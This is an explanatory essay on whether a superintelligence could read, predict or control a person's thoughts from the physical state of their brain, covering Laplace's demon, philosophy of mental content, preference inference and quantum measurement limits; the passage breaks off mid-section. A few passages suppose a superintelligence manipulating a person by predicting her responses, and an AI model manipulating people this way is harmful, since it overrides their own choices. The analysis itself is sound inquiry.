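# Could a superintelligence infer a person's thoughts from the complete physical state of their brain?

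## The claim, its premises and the background it needs

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described an imaginary intellect that knows, at one instant, every force at work in nature and the position of every object. If this intellect could also analyse all the data, he wrote in his *Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, a single formula would give it the movements of the largest bodies and of the lightest atom, and "nothing would be uncertain" for it. Others had described similar ideas earlier, including Roger Boscovich in 1758 and Baron d'Holbach in 1770, but Laplace's version became the best known and is now called Laplace's demon. Brains consist of atoms, so the intellect would know the motion of every atom in every head. If thoughts depend only on those atoms, it would seem able to know the thoughts as well.

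A few lines later, Laplace adds that the human mind, despite its success in astronomy, will always remain "infinitely removed" from such an intellect. In *Science of Chaos or Chaos in Science?*, the physicist Jean Bricmont (1996) points out that the passage comes from a book about probability, which Laplace treated as a way to reason with incomplete knowledge. Laplace made a conditional claim about what would follow from total knowledge and offered no way to acquire it, so popular accounts that credit him with a dream of perfect prediction are wrong.

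The idea has returned in writing about superintelligence, with a machine as the intellect. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, defines a superintelligence as something with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or arbitrarily large computing power, memory and bandwidth, that is still bound by the laws of physics. It cites Laplace's passage as one reason people assume that such a system's power would have practically no limit, then argues against that assumption. The definition is deliberately generous. Weaker ones exist, but any limit on a superintelligence of this kind also applies to everything less intelligent, so this definition is the right one for asking what intelligence could never do.

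Other authors also start from what physics permits but draw broader conclusions. The page *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares transistors, which switch billions of times a second, with neurons, which it says send at most about a hundred signals a second. By that comparison, even a machine that used 1,000 transistor steps for each neural signal could think 10,000 times faster than a person. (Some neurons fire several hundred times a second, which lowers the factor but doesn't undermine the argument.) This argument is about speed of thought, and a very fast thinker would still need a source of data about the particular person's brain.

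### Reading, predicting and controlling

Suppose a woman has two job offers, one in her hometown and a better-paid one abroad. She has told nobody which one she is inclined to take.

*Reading* her mind means inferring what she is thinking now, for example that she leans towards the job abroad and is imagining how her father will take it. *Predicting* means inferring what she will think or do later. An exact prediction might be that she accepts the job abroad at 9.40 on Friday, in an email with a particular wording. A probabilistic prediction might be that she has an 80 per cent chance of going abroad. *Controlling* means choosing inputs that lead her to a particular thought or act. A controller working for the employer in her home town would choose the message, the time to send it and perhaps a photograph of the old high street to make her stay.

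Someone can easily have one of these three abilities without the others, though people often treat them as successive levels of a single ability. Her sister may give good odds on Friday's decision without knowing anything about her neurons. The home employer may win her over by doubling the salary, with no idea what she was thinking. And if she has not made up her mind, someone who reads her thoughts perfectly will learn only that she is undecided, because there is no decision in her head yet to find.

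Prediction from outside is unreliable when the available evidence leaves something out. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model that has learned from a person's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up, because the diary contains far less information than the diarist's brain. Access to the brain's physical state matters because it could supply the missing information.

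The full argument, from the physical state of a brain to power over the person, has five premises:

1. **The state fixes the thoughts.** Two people whose brains were in exactly the same physical state would be thinking the same thing. Philosophers call the general relation *supervenience*: no mental difference without a physical difference.
2. **An observer can measure the state.** The measurement has to be fine enough for the purpose, and it has to work on a living person.
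3. **A computer can work out the thoughts from the state.** Someone who holds the full list of physical facts can translate it into "she is leaning towards the job abroad".
4. **A computer can work out later states from the present one.**
5. **Prediction gives control.** Whoever can predict her response to every possible input can search for the input that produces the response they want.

Reading her thoughts needs only premises 1, 2 and 3. Predicting what she will *do* needs premises 2 and 4. Whether she signs a contract, for example, is a fact about a hand and a piece of paper, so a forecaster can predict it without knowing how brain states relate to thoughts. Predicting what she will *think* on Friday also needs premises 1 and 3, applied to the state of her brain on Friday. Control by this route needs premises 2, 4 and 5, plus 1 and 3 if the target is a thought rather than an act. Heninger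 and Johnson also connect prediction with control, saying that manipulation is easier for someone who can predict how a person will respond to whatever they see or hear, and harder where even a superintelligence cannot predict the response.

Premise 4 also depends on data from outside the brain. If her father rings on Thursday evening, no amount of data about her brain on Monday will include that call. An exact forecast over several days needs the state of a fair amount of the world around her, or at least a list of everything that will reach her senses.

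Defining superintelligence generously, as having unlimited cognition and computing, supports some premises more than others. It would help most with premises 3 and 4, and probably a good deal with premise 5, where much of the work is search. It does nothing for premise 1, whose truth doesn't depend on what anyone can calculate. It helps somewhat with premise 2, because a more intelligent engineer builds better instruments and gets more out of poor data, but physics sets limits that no amount of intelligence can remove. One such limit, proved by the no-cloning theorem, is that no physical process can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state.

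### Determined, knowable, computable, predictable

Much of the disagreement about the five premises comes from four words that sound alike.

A future event is *determined* if the present state of the world and the laws of nature allow only that event. If the laws are stochastic, even the complete present state fixes only a probability for each outcome. Whether the basic laws are deterministic depends on how one interprets quantum mechanics, and physicists still disagree about that. The word also applies to the present, where a person's brain state determines her thoughts if it allows only one set of them.

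A fact is *knowable* to an observer who can get the information. Bricmont uses a clock to distinguish this from determinism. If a perfectly regular clock is locked in a drawer, nobody outside can tell where its hands are, but it still runs deterministically. He says that determinism concerns how nature behaves, while predictability concerns what human beings can observe, analyse and compute. For a superintelligence, one has to replace "human beings" with "any observer that obeys physics". This changes what counts as predictable, but predictability is still distinct from determinism.

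An answer is *efficiently computable* if the number of steps needed to find it grows only polynomially with the size of the input, for instance as its square or cube. The product of two 300-digit prime numbers determines those primes, but nobody has published a method by which an ordinary computer could recover them from it in a reasonable time. So someone can have all the data that determines a fact and still have no practical way to work it out.

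*Predictable* is the loosest of the four, because it depends on how much error one tolerates and how far ahead one looks. It does not require determinism. On the standard reading of quantum mechanics, nothing determines which atom in a lump of radium decays next, but physicists can forecast very accurately how much radium will be left in a century. Long forecasts may also be worthless when events are fully determined, as in a chaotic system, where tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially.

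Someone who argues that a superintelligence could know what the woman will choose because her brain is a physical system skips the steps in between. The astrophysicist Martín López-Corredoira (2016), who applies Laplace's passage to human choice in *Against Free Will in the Contemporary Natural Sciences*, firmly believes that decisions are physical. His essay is a polemic, but he carefully separates reductionism about what things *are* from any claim about what the sciences can know or derive. He defends only the former, on which a person is the sum of their parts and the interactions between them. One can accept everything he says about human beings and remain undecided on premises 2, 3 and 4.

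### Neurons, synapses and how many there are

A *neuron* is a nerve cell. It receives signals from other neurons along branches called dendrites and sends its own along a fibre called an axon. The signal is a *spike*, a pulse in the voltage across the cell's outer membrane that lasts about a thousandth of a second. *Ion channels*, proteins that form pores in the membrane, produce the spike by opening and closing to let charged atoms such as sodium and potassium flow through. The axon of one neuron usually meets another neuron at a *synapse*, a junction where an arriving spike releases chemicals that make the receiving cell more or less likely to spike. Synapses differ in strength, and changes in their strength are a large part of how brains learn.

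The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons. The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* adds 84 billion other cells, mostly supporting cells called glia, and places about 16 billion of the neurons in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traces the 86 billion figure to a single study of four men's brains, and notes that the only other study with the same method, on five women, found an average of 67 billion. By his analysis, the defensible range for the average is 61 to 99 billion.

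Estimates of the number of synapses are even rougher. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) reports one estimate of 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion) for the whole brain and another of 1.5 × 10¹⁴ for the neocortex, which cannot both be right because the neocortex is only part of the brain. Estimates per neuron range from 1,000 to about 30,000. A total of 10¹⁴ is accurate enough for this report, though it could be off by a factor of ten.

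### What "complete state" could mean

"The complete physical state of the brain" is ambiguous because it doesn't specify a level of detail. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published a roadmap for whole brain emulation, meaning a computer simulation detailed enough to reproduce the behaviour of a particular brain. They distinguished eleven levels of description, from large functional modules down to quantum interactions. The table lists the levels most relevant here.

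| Level | What the description lists | Number of items | Data for one moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum state | The joint state of all the particles | About 10²⁶ atoms | No usable figure |
| Atoms | Kind and position of each atom | About 10²⁶ | About 10²⁷ bytes |
| Molecules | Kind, position, velocity and condition of each molecule | About 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁶ bytes |
| Cell chemistry | Amounts of proteins and other substances in tiny compartments | About 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁹ bytes |
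| Wiring | Which neurons connect, and how strongly | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses | 1.5 to 8 × 10¹⁵ bytes |
| Activity | Which neurons are firing | 8.6 × 10¹⁰ neurons | 10¹⁰ bytes |

The figures for molecules and cell chemistry, and the higher one for wiring, come from the Future of Humanity Institute roadmap. The roadmap has only a question mark in its quantum row. Quantum states are hard to describe because particles can share a joint state, so a general description doubles in length with every two-state particle added. Describing three hundred such particles already takes about 10⁹⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

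The atomic row takes a little arithmetic. An average brain weighs about 1,400 grams, according to *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*, and most of that is water. Eighteen grams of water contain 6 × 10²³ molecules of three atoms each, so 1,400 grams contain about 1.4 × 10²⁶ atoms. To give an atom's position, divide each of the three dimensions into 2³³ steps, or 8.6 billion. Across a brain 15 centimetres long one step is then about 0.02 nanometres, roughly a tenth of the distance between two bonded atoms. That costs 33 bits per dimension and 99 in all, and a few more bits name the element. Call it 100 bits per atom:

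10²⁶ atoms × 100 bits = 10²⁸ bits, or about 10²⁷ bytes.

This is a still photograph. In a living brain the atoms are moving, and their velocities would about double the figure.

Now the same sum for synapses. The Salk Institute's *Memory capacity of brain is 10 times more than previously thought* describes measurements that sort synapses into about 26 distinguishable sizes. Size goes with strength, and picking one of 26 sizes takes 4.7 bits:

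10¹⁴ synapses × 4.7 bits = 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits, or about 60 terabytes.

The synaptic strengths would fit on a few large hard drives. They take up some twenty trillion times less space than the atomic description, but this slightly understates the storage needed, because a list of strengths is useless without a record of which neurons each synapse joins. For each synapse's address, Nowinski allows five bytes to identify each of the two neurons and two bytes for the contact point on each, or 14 bytes in total. The addresses take up over twenty times as much space as the strengths. Together, the strengths and addresses of 10¹⁴ synapses take up about 1.5 petabytes (1.5 × 10¹⁵ bytes), which is still nearly a trillion times less than the atomic description.

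Activity seems to need the least storage of all. If each neuron is either firing or silent, one bit per neuron gives 86 billion bits, or 11 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* site calls this picture of the brain naive, since spikes rise and fall at different speeds and a neuron is often somewhere between firing and not firing. Thoughts also take time, so a superintelligence would want a series of snapshots rather than just one. A thousand snapshots a second would produce about 10¹⁴ bits per second. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* quotes a much higher estimate, 5.5 × 10¹⁶ bits per second, for the information that spikes carry. If that estimate counts each spike at every synapse it reaches, this would roughly account for the difference, because each spike reaches a thousand synapses or more.

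The amount of storage needed therefore does little to settle whether a superintelligence could infer thoughts from a brain's physical state. Nowinski thinks that Frontier, the most powerful supercomputer when he wrote, could handle a human wiring diagram with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron. Even a record of every atom in the brain would break no law of physics. A memory that used ten atoms per bit would need 1,000 atoms for every atom it described, and would fill somewhat more than a cubic metre.

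The more important question is which row is enough. Replacing fine detail with summary variables that suffice for the purpose is called *coarse-graining*, and it works when the large-scale behaviour does not depend on the small-scale particulars. It works for a computer, whose logic can be followed exactly while ignoring the individual electrons, but fails for turbulent fluids. The Future of Humanity Institute roadmap assumes that brains, like computers, can be coarse-grained at some level above the atom, and says that whole brain emulation is infeasible if they cannot. In an informal poll at the workshop behind the roadmap, most participants expected the sufficient level to lie somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and the chemistry of the cell, though two thought the states and locations of protein complexes might be necessary, at least to begin with. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli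 and colleagues still list the question of which biological details are necessary as central and unresolved. They also note that the standard method of mapping wiring, electron microscopy of thin slices of a dead brain, records very little about ion channels and receptor types, which help determine how strongly a synapse acts and how readily a neuron fires. A wiring diagram plus a recording of the spikes may therefore still not capture the complete neural state.

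It is therefore easy to switch between descriptions of the brain's state without noticing. Premise 1 is most secure in the top row of the table: if the full quantum state of a brain does not fix the thoughts, it is hard to see what else inside the skull could. Premise 2 is most believable in the bottom rows, where the data would fit on existing machines. Someone who defends premise 1 using the top row and premise 2 using the bottom rows is describing two different states, and the argument works only if the coarse description keeps whatever in the fine one makes the woman's thought a thought about the job abroad.

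## Whether the state of a brain fixes what the person is thinking

Premise 1 is that thoughts supervene on the physical state of the brain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005), A-properties supervene on B-properties if two things cannot differ in their A-properties without also differing in their B-properties. The entry gives the example of a forger who copies an El Greco exactly, down to the position of every molecule of pigment. The copy must have the same colours and shapes as the original, since those supervene on the molecules, but it will sell for much less at Sotheby's because a painting's price also depends on who painted it. Premise 1 assumes that a person's thoughts are fixed by their brain as the colours are fixed by the molecules, but several philosophers have argued that thoughts, like the price, depend partly on outside facts.

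Supervenience allows many physical states to go with one thought. A person could lose a few million water molecules from their brain and go on thinking the same thing. If a change that small altered the thought, no coarse description of the brain would be enough to infer it.

Supervenience is also a weaker claim than reduction. A philosopher who reduces thoughts to brain states has to say which physical property each kind of thought is, or show how the facts about thoughts follow from the physical facts. Someone who claims only supervenience doesn't have to do either. Supervenience alone is also little help to an observer. If thoughts supervene on brain states, then anyone with an exact duplicate of the woman's brain would be having the same thought. But a brain is unlikely ever to return to an earlier arrangement of its 10²⁶ atoms, so the observer can't expect to find a duplicate and needs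 a general rule for inferring thoughts from states. Supervenience guarantees only that each state has one correct answer. The rule might be as irregular as the pairing of names and numbers in a telephone directory, or it might take too long to compute, as some people argue it would for a conscious mind running on an encrypted computer.

The "cannot" in the definition can mean ruled out by logic or, more weakly, ruled out by the laws of nature. Some philosophers, such as David Chalmers, think that a *zombie*, a creature physically identical to a conscious person but with no experience at all, is logically possible. They mostly agree that the laws of nature in our world rule zombies out. The weaker sense is enough for inferring thoughts from a brain. Similarly, metals that conduct electricity well also conduct heat well, and an engineer can use this law to infer one from the other whether or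 not logic requires it.

### If there is a soul

Interactionist dualists believe that the mind is a non-physical thing that receives signals from the brain and acts back on it. Descartes held this view in the seventeenth century, and the neurophysiologist John Eccles defended a version in the twentieth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even a Cartesian dualist accepts some form of supervenience. Such a dualist could believe that if two brains have identical histories, the minds connected to them are in the same state. But dualists of this kind have no reason to accept premise 1, which requires the brain's state at one moment to fix the state of the mind.

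If they are right, a perfect record of the woman's brain would leave something out, but that would not make her mind unreadable. A soul that can make her hand sign a contract has to move some of the atoms in her brain in ways that physics without souls would not predict. A superintelligence could try to infer what the soul was doing from those movements, as astronomers found Neptune from the unexplained motion of Uranus. Only thoughts with no effect on her brain would stay completely hidden, and she could never tell anyone about those, because her brain controls her speech. Researchers have not found deviations of this kind, but they also haven't tracked the particles in a living brain closely enough to rule them out.

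### Solving for Karl

In *Radical Interpretation*, David Lewis (1974) asked what general rule might connect physical facts to thoughts. He imagines that we know everything about a man, Karl, as a physical system but nothing about his mind. We know the mass and charge of every particle in him, what light and sound he absorbs, how he moves, his whole physical history and what would have happened if things had been different. From these facts, we have to work out what he believes, what he desires and what his words mean.

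Lewis asks how the physical facts *determine* the mental ones, and he says that the "mighty knower" who solves the problem is only a way of dramatising this question. He presupposes supervenience, meaning that two Karls with the same physical facts could not differ in mind. He adds six constraints, which he takes from the common-sense theory that people use to understand one another.

Two of these principles are the main constraints on beliefs and desires. Under the *Principle of Charity*, we should ascribe to Karl the beliefs that a reasonable person would have reached from his life's evidence, and desires that we can make sense of given our own, with allowances for his upbringing. Under the *Rationalization Principle*, his beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what his body does. Lewis uses decision theory to make this precise. Of the things Karl could do at a given moment,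 the one he does should have the highest expected utility according to his own beliefs and desires. The data here are only physical movements, such as the path his fingers follow, because describing him as signing a cheque is already an interpretation.

The other four concern language. Karl and the people he talks to should mostly try to speak the truth and expect the same of each other (*Truthfulness*). The meanings of his sentences should follow from a finite and preferably simple set of rules (*Generativity*). His beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say, unless he has a reason for secrecy (*Manifestation*). A belief should come out the same whether we state it in his language or ours (*Triangle*). Lewis prefers to work out Karl's beliefs and desires from his behaviour and life history first, and then work out what his sentences mean. If the problem can't be split up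 like that, he says, the mighty knower can try every complete solution and see which ones fit.

Manifestation doesn't help much with the woman, because she is keeping her thoughts to herself. But she has seen the salary, and she has been looking at flats in the foreign city late at night, which makes sense if she leans towards going. An interpreter who used Charity and Rationalization would probably infer correctly which way she leans, and could check that conclusion against everything else she does.

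Lewis concedes that the constraints sometimes won't give exactly one answer. There may be several ways to divide a sentence into meaningful parts without changing the meaning of the whole. A person may also be so confused, as a compulsive thief may be in his desires, that no interpretation fits well and several fit equally badly. But Lewis refuses to believe that two really different interpretations could both fit perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints. He introduces this view with the word "Credo" ("I believe"), marking it as a conviction for which he has no proof.

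His data also go well beyond the brain at one moment, since they include Karl's body and past. Nine years later, in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis reduced what the interpreter needs to know about the individual. He now wanted a scheme that would assign beliefs and desires to anyone of Karl's kind from their physical state at that moment. Finding the scheme takes a great deal of evidence, because it has to fit people in general, over time and in circumstances they might have faced. Once an observer has it, one person's physical state at a given moment is enough to interpret them. For someone who thinks mind reading is possible, this is about the best version of premise 1.

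It has an odd consequence, which Lewis illustrates with a pocket calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. A certain hardware state counts as having a particular number in register 17 because of what that state does in normal 58Cs. It still counts as having that number there in a defective 58C, even if it does something else in that one. Similarly, whether a state of Karl's brain is the desire for fame depends partly on what such states do in other people.

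### Same brain, different thoughts

Several thought experiments are meant to show that thoughts depend on even more than that. In 1975 Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, XYZ. In 1750, before anyone could have told the two liquids apart, a man on Earth thinks that water is wet, and his double on Twin Earth seems to think the same thing. Putnam argued that the word "water" refers to H₂O when the man uses it and to XYZ when his double does, and later philosophers extended the point from words to thoughts. But brains are mostly water, so the doubles can't be physically identical. Stephen Rainey's *Neurorights versus Externalism about Mental Content* (2025) avoids this problem by using gold instead.

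Tyler Burge's 1979 case varies the language instead of the chemistry. A man with arthritis comes to think that it has spread to his thigh. He is wrong, because arthritis by definition affects the joints. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same brain and the same history of aches, in a country where doctors also use the word "arthritis" for some pains in the thigh. There he says the same thing and is right. Burge concludes that the man in the other country doesn't have a belief about arthritis, since his word stands for a different ailment. The two beliefs differ because people in the two countries use the word differently.

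Donald Davidson went further in 1987. He imagined that lightning strikes a swamp, destroys him and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. Swampman, as he called the copy, walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson held that Swampman doesn't recognise the friends, because it has never met them, and that its words mean nothing, because it never learned them. On his view, it has no thoughts. Many philosophers find that very hard to accept of something that can hold a conversation, and Swampman is much weaker evidence than the other two cases. But it isolates the role of history, since Davidson and Swampman can have the same surroundings.

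Philosophers call the part of a thought's meaning that depends on the thinker's surroundings or history its *wide content*. If Putnam and Burge are right, premise 1 is strictly false for wide content, and an observer also needs to know about the world around the brain. In discussing devices said to read minds, Rainey likewise argues that the brain is not enough to identify mental content, though he accepts that brain data can support predictions about it.

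This would probably not be much of an obstacle for a superintelligence. It could learn what "water" refers to for everybody on Earth from one chemical analysis, and what "arthritis" means from a medical dictionary. Particular people and things take a bit more work. Suppose the woman's father has an identical twin whom she has never met. The face and voice she imagines fit both men equally well, but her thought is about her father because he brought her up. An observer who had only her brain state could describe the man in great detail and still not know which twin he is. A birth certificate would identify him, and is much easier to obtain than a recording of a brain.

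Wide content also makes no difference to what she does, as long as her body and the signals that reach it stay the same, so an observer who only wants to predict her movements can ignore it. Putnam's doubles both reach for a glass when they are thirsty, and Swampman signs whatever Davidson would have signed.

### The part that is in the head

One reply is that the mind reader is looking for *narrow content* rather than wide content. Lewis distinguishes ordinary reports of belief from belief "in a narrowly psychological sense", which is the narrow kind. It governs behaviour and depends on brain states and their causal roles. He borrows an example from Saul Kripke. Pierre has heard of a city under the name "Londres" and believes that it is pretty. The city is London, so we can say that Pierre believes London is pretty. If his surroundings had been different, the city he had heard of as "Londres"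 might have been Bristol, and he would have believed that Bristol was pretty, even though everything in his head would have been the same.

In *Lewis on Intentionality*, Robert Stalnaker calls Lewis's strategy the most explicit and well-developed one he knows for explaining the content of thoughts starting from the thinker's internal states. The strategy supports most of what a believer in mind reading would claim. On this view, the doubles on Earth and Twin Earth share a thought about the clear liquid that people around them drink, and the woman's thought is about the man with a particular face who taught her to ride a bicycle. Swampman also has Davidson's narrow beliefs, if we count him as human.

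Narrow content is hard to put into words, though. "The city he has heard of under the name of Londres" still contains the words "city" and "name", and a follower of Burge can ask what fixes their meaning. Any sentence a mind-reading machine prints will use the words of a public language and so carry wide content. By Lewis's own account, even narrow beliefs depend partly on other people's brains, as with the calculator. So the brain's state alone probably fixes how a person will reason and act, but an observer has to know something about the rest of the world to say in English what the person is thinking.

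### Could two readings fit equally well?

W. V. Quine raised a different problem in 1960. In his example, a linguist hears someone say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit", and with suitable changes to the translation of other words, such as "same", either choice fits everything the speaker would ever say. Quine concluded that nothing makes one of these translations the correct one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, the general claim is that there can never be "one unique, correct way" of determining what people mean and believe. This is a claim about the facts themselves, so more data would not help.

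The rabbit example matters little for mind reading. If the woman is worrying about her father on one interpretation and about undetached parts of her father on the other, it makes no practical difference which the machine reports.

Daniel Dennett's doubts are more relevant because they concern the brain directly. In *Brain Writing and Mind Reading* (1975), he considers the idea that brains store beliefs as something like sentences in a neural code, which a scientist might learn to read or even write. He imagines a surgeon who writes into an only child's brain the belief that he has an older brother in Cleveland. When someone asks whether he has siblings, the man mentions the brother. When asked for the brother's name, he may be baffled and withdraw the claim, in which case the surgeon gave him a verbal tic rather than a belief. Or he may insist that he has a brother and is also an only child,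 in which case the surgeon has damaged his ability to reason. To have the belief, he would need many others to go with it, so no single inscription in the brain could be the belief on its own.

If a belief is a pattern across everything a person does and would do, then two different patterns might fit a person equally well. An analogy with codebreaking suggests that this seldom happens. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, possible keys, yet around thirty letters of coded English are usually enough to leave only one sensible message. A whole human life constrains an interpretation far more than thirty letters constrain a key, so rival interpretations that fit equally well but differ about anything important should be extremely rare. This makes it hard to believe that people's thoughts are indeterminate in general. However, a codebreaker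 knows there is a message to recover, while Quine and Dennett doubt that there is always a definite thought in the head to recover. The argument is also weaker where a person's thoughts are vague or conflicting.

### What she wants and how well she chooses

There is one place where rival interpretations are easy to construct. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study a machine that watches a person and tries to work out what they want. They assume that it already knows the person's *policy*, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation. They describe the person by a reward function R, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality and bias. The machine knows the policy π and has to find p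 and R such that

p(R) = π.

The trouble is that *any* R will do. For whatever values one likes to pick, there is a planner that turns them into the observed behaviour, if only because a planner can ignore the values and output π regardless. Suppose that the woman takes the job in her home town. At least three accounts fit:

| What she wants | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| To live near her father | Picks what she wants most | Takes the job at home |
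| To live far from her father | Picks what she wants least | Takes the job at home |
| Nothing in particular | Would take the job at home whatever she wanted | Takes the job at home |

A scientist would normally throw out the silly accounts because they are more complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this fails. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair (p, R). Given any correct pair, a short extra program can compute the policy from it and build a silly pair out of that, so the silly pairs are always within a small constant of the simplest pair possible. Reversing both signs, so that the person wants the opposite and always chooses the worst, also costs almost nothing. (This assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could rig a language to make any chosen account short.)

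They then argue that the sensible account is much longer than the silly ones because it has to describe human biases in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This is a conjecture with mostly qualitative support. But even without it, the machine cannot use simplicity to tell a person's values from their exact opposite. If it acts on its guess, then whatever it does, its loss under some possible reward function is at least half the loss from the worst possible mistake.

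Armstrong and Mindermann's proof concerns behaviour, so it leaves open whether an observer who sees inside the brain can do better. Knowing the mechanism clearly helps. Suppose some of the woman's neurons track how good each outcome would be, and her choice changes when their activity changes. Then her choice depends on what she wants, and the last row of the table, where she takes the job at home regardless of what she wants, is wrong.

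The middle row is harder to rule out. Suppose that certain neurons fire strongly at the thought of living abroad, and that she avoids whatever makes them fire. We would say that these neurons register dread and that she is choosing sensibly, but the same wiring also fits the description that they register desire and she is choosing perversely. We prefer the first description because we assume that people mostly go for what they want, which is Lewis's Rationalization Principle. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this *normative* and say that no amount of observation can supply them. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about each other's motives.

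These shared assumptions easily rule out the perverse account, but they help less with ordinary human weakness. The woman might stay because a phone call from her father made her feel guilty. A complete brain record could show exactly how the guilt tipped her decision, but not whether the guilt is part of what she really values or a pressure that made her act against it. Her friends might disagree about that even if they knew everything. A superintelligence could judge such cases the way people usually do, but it would then be adopting their assumptions, not finding the answer in her neurons.

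None of this limits how well a machine can predict a person's actions. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setup, the machine predicts every action perfectly without identifying what the person wants.

### Thoughts, beliefs and things she has never considered

Whether a brain state fixes what she is thinking also depends on what counts as thinking. The easiest case is a conscious thought she is having now, such as imagining her father's face when she tells him. Such a thought lasts about a second and presumably depends on which neurons are active during that time.

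She also believes that her bank closes on Sundays, even when she is asleep. This belief may have no trace in the current activity of her neurons. If the strengths of her synapses hold it, a recording of spikes could run for weeks without picking it up. Some of what she knows may not be in her head. Andy Clark and David Chalmers, whose argument Rainey summarises, hold that a notebook can be part of someone's memory if the person relies on it as they would on their own recall. On that view, if she relies in this way on a list on her phone of reasons for and against each job, an observer who has only her brain lacks some of what she knows, though a phone is much easier to access than a brain.

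Many standing beliefs have no separate record in the brain. In a reply to critics reprinted in *Brainstorms*, Dennett asks whether believing that 100 is less than 101 is a different state from believing that 100 is less than 102, and whether we should expect to find a distinct physical state for each. A person has infinitely many such beliefs but a finite number of synapses. Dennett compares searching for all these states to looking for a trail of molecules along every line of longitude because there is a bronze plaque at Greenwich. The state of a person's brain still fixes that they believe these things, in the sense that an identical brain would answer the same questions in the same way. But an observer can't look up such a belief and has to work out what the person would say if asked.

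That is even more true of dispositions that nothing has ever triggered. She has never considered whether she would turn down the foreign job if her father cried on the phone, and he has never done so. If the laws of nature are deterministic, her state and the exact sounds of the call would together settle her response. If the laws are not deterministic, her state and those sounds would settle the odds of each response. But there are countless possible calls, and she might give in after one and not after another in which he pauses a little longer. To say in general whether she would turn down the job, an observer would have to predict her responses to a representative sample of these calls, which requires premise 4.

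### Someone who has not made up her mind

Now suppose that on Monday the woman really hasn't decided. What does the state of her brain fix about her choice?

The state of her brain on Monday may fix a good deal about Friday. If the world is deterministic, that state and everything that will reach her during the week together settle which job she takes. But on Monday she hasn't yet decided, even unconsciously, just as a tossed coin isn't showing heads while it is still in the air, even if its landing is already settled. She will decide later in the week, perhaps after a bad night's sleep and a talk with her sister.

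She may not have a single present preference for a mind reader to infer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite survey research in which people's judgements about their own values changed with the order of the questions. She may say she would rather go abroad if someone first asks her about money, but that she would rather stay if they first ask about her family. Both dispositions are in her brain at once, and asking either question will probably push her a little towards the answer it prompts.

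When several interpretations fit a person equally well, Lewis suggests that we could credit the person with only what all the interpretations agree on or, more daringly, with everything that any of them assigns. On the cautious option, the woman wants the money and wants to be near her father, but has no overall preference between the jobs. On the daring one, she prefers each job to the other. An exact copy of her would be undecided in the same way, so the case is consistent with supervenience. But a machine that reported on Monday that she preferred the job abroad would be wrong about her preference that day, even if she accepted that job on Friday.

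## What quantum physics and heat allow an observer to know

Premise 2 is that an observer can measure the state of a brain. Quantum mechanics and thermodynamics, the theory of heat, set limits on every possible instrument. These limits are severe for an observer who wants to know about atoms, but nearly irrelevant for one who only wants to know which neurons are firing.

### Locating a sodium ion

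The uncertainty principle, which Werner Heisenberg discovered in 1927, concerns a particle's position and its momentum (mass times velocity). If Δx is the spread in position and Δp the spread in momentum, then

Δx × Δp ≥ ħ/2,

where ħ is a constant of nature, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. On the standard reading, this has nothing to do with clumsy measurement. A particle simply has no state in which both quantities are sharp, so there is no exact pair of values for a better instrument to find.

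Sodium ions, which are charged atoms, carry much of the current when a neuron fires. One of them has a mass of 3.8 × 10⁻²⁶ kilograms. Suppose an observer locates it to within 0.1 nanometres, about half the width of the ion. Its velocity is then uncertain by at least

Δv = ħ/(2mΔx) = 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ / (2 × 3.8 × 10⁻²⁶ × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 14 metres per second.

At body temperature, the typical speed of such an ion along any one direction is √(kT/m), where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. This is about 335 metres per second, so the observer can know the velocity to within about 4 per cent.

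That precision lets an observer follow the ion only briefly, because the ion keeps colliding with water molecules. *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (Tegmark, 1999) gives figures that imply a collision about every 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. The ion's direction after a collision depends on exactly where it hits, and an error of 0.1 nanometres is a third of the distance between neighbouring water molecules. After a few collisions, the observer cannot tell which way the ion is going. Measuring its starting position more precisely doesn't help much, because its velocity becomes proportionally less certain. Nobody can forecast the path of one ion in water for much more than a picosecond (a trillionth of a second).

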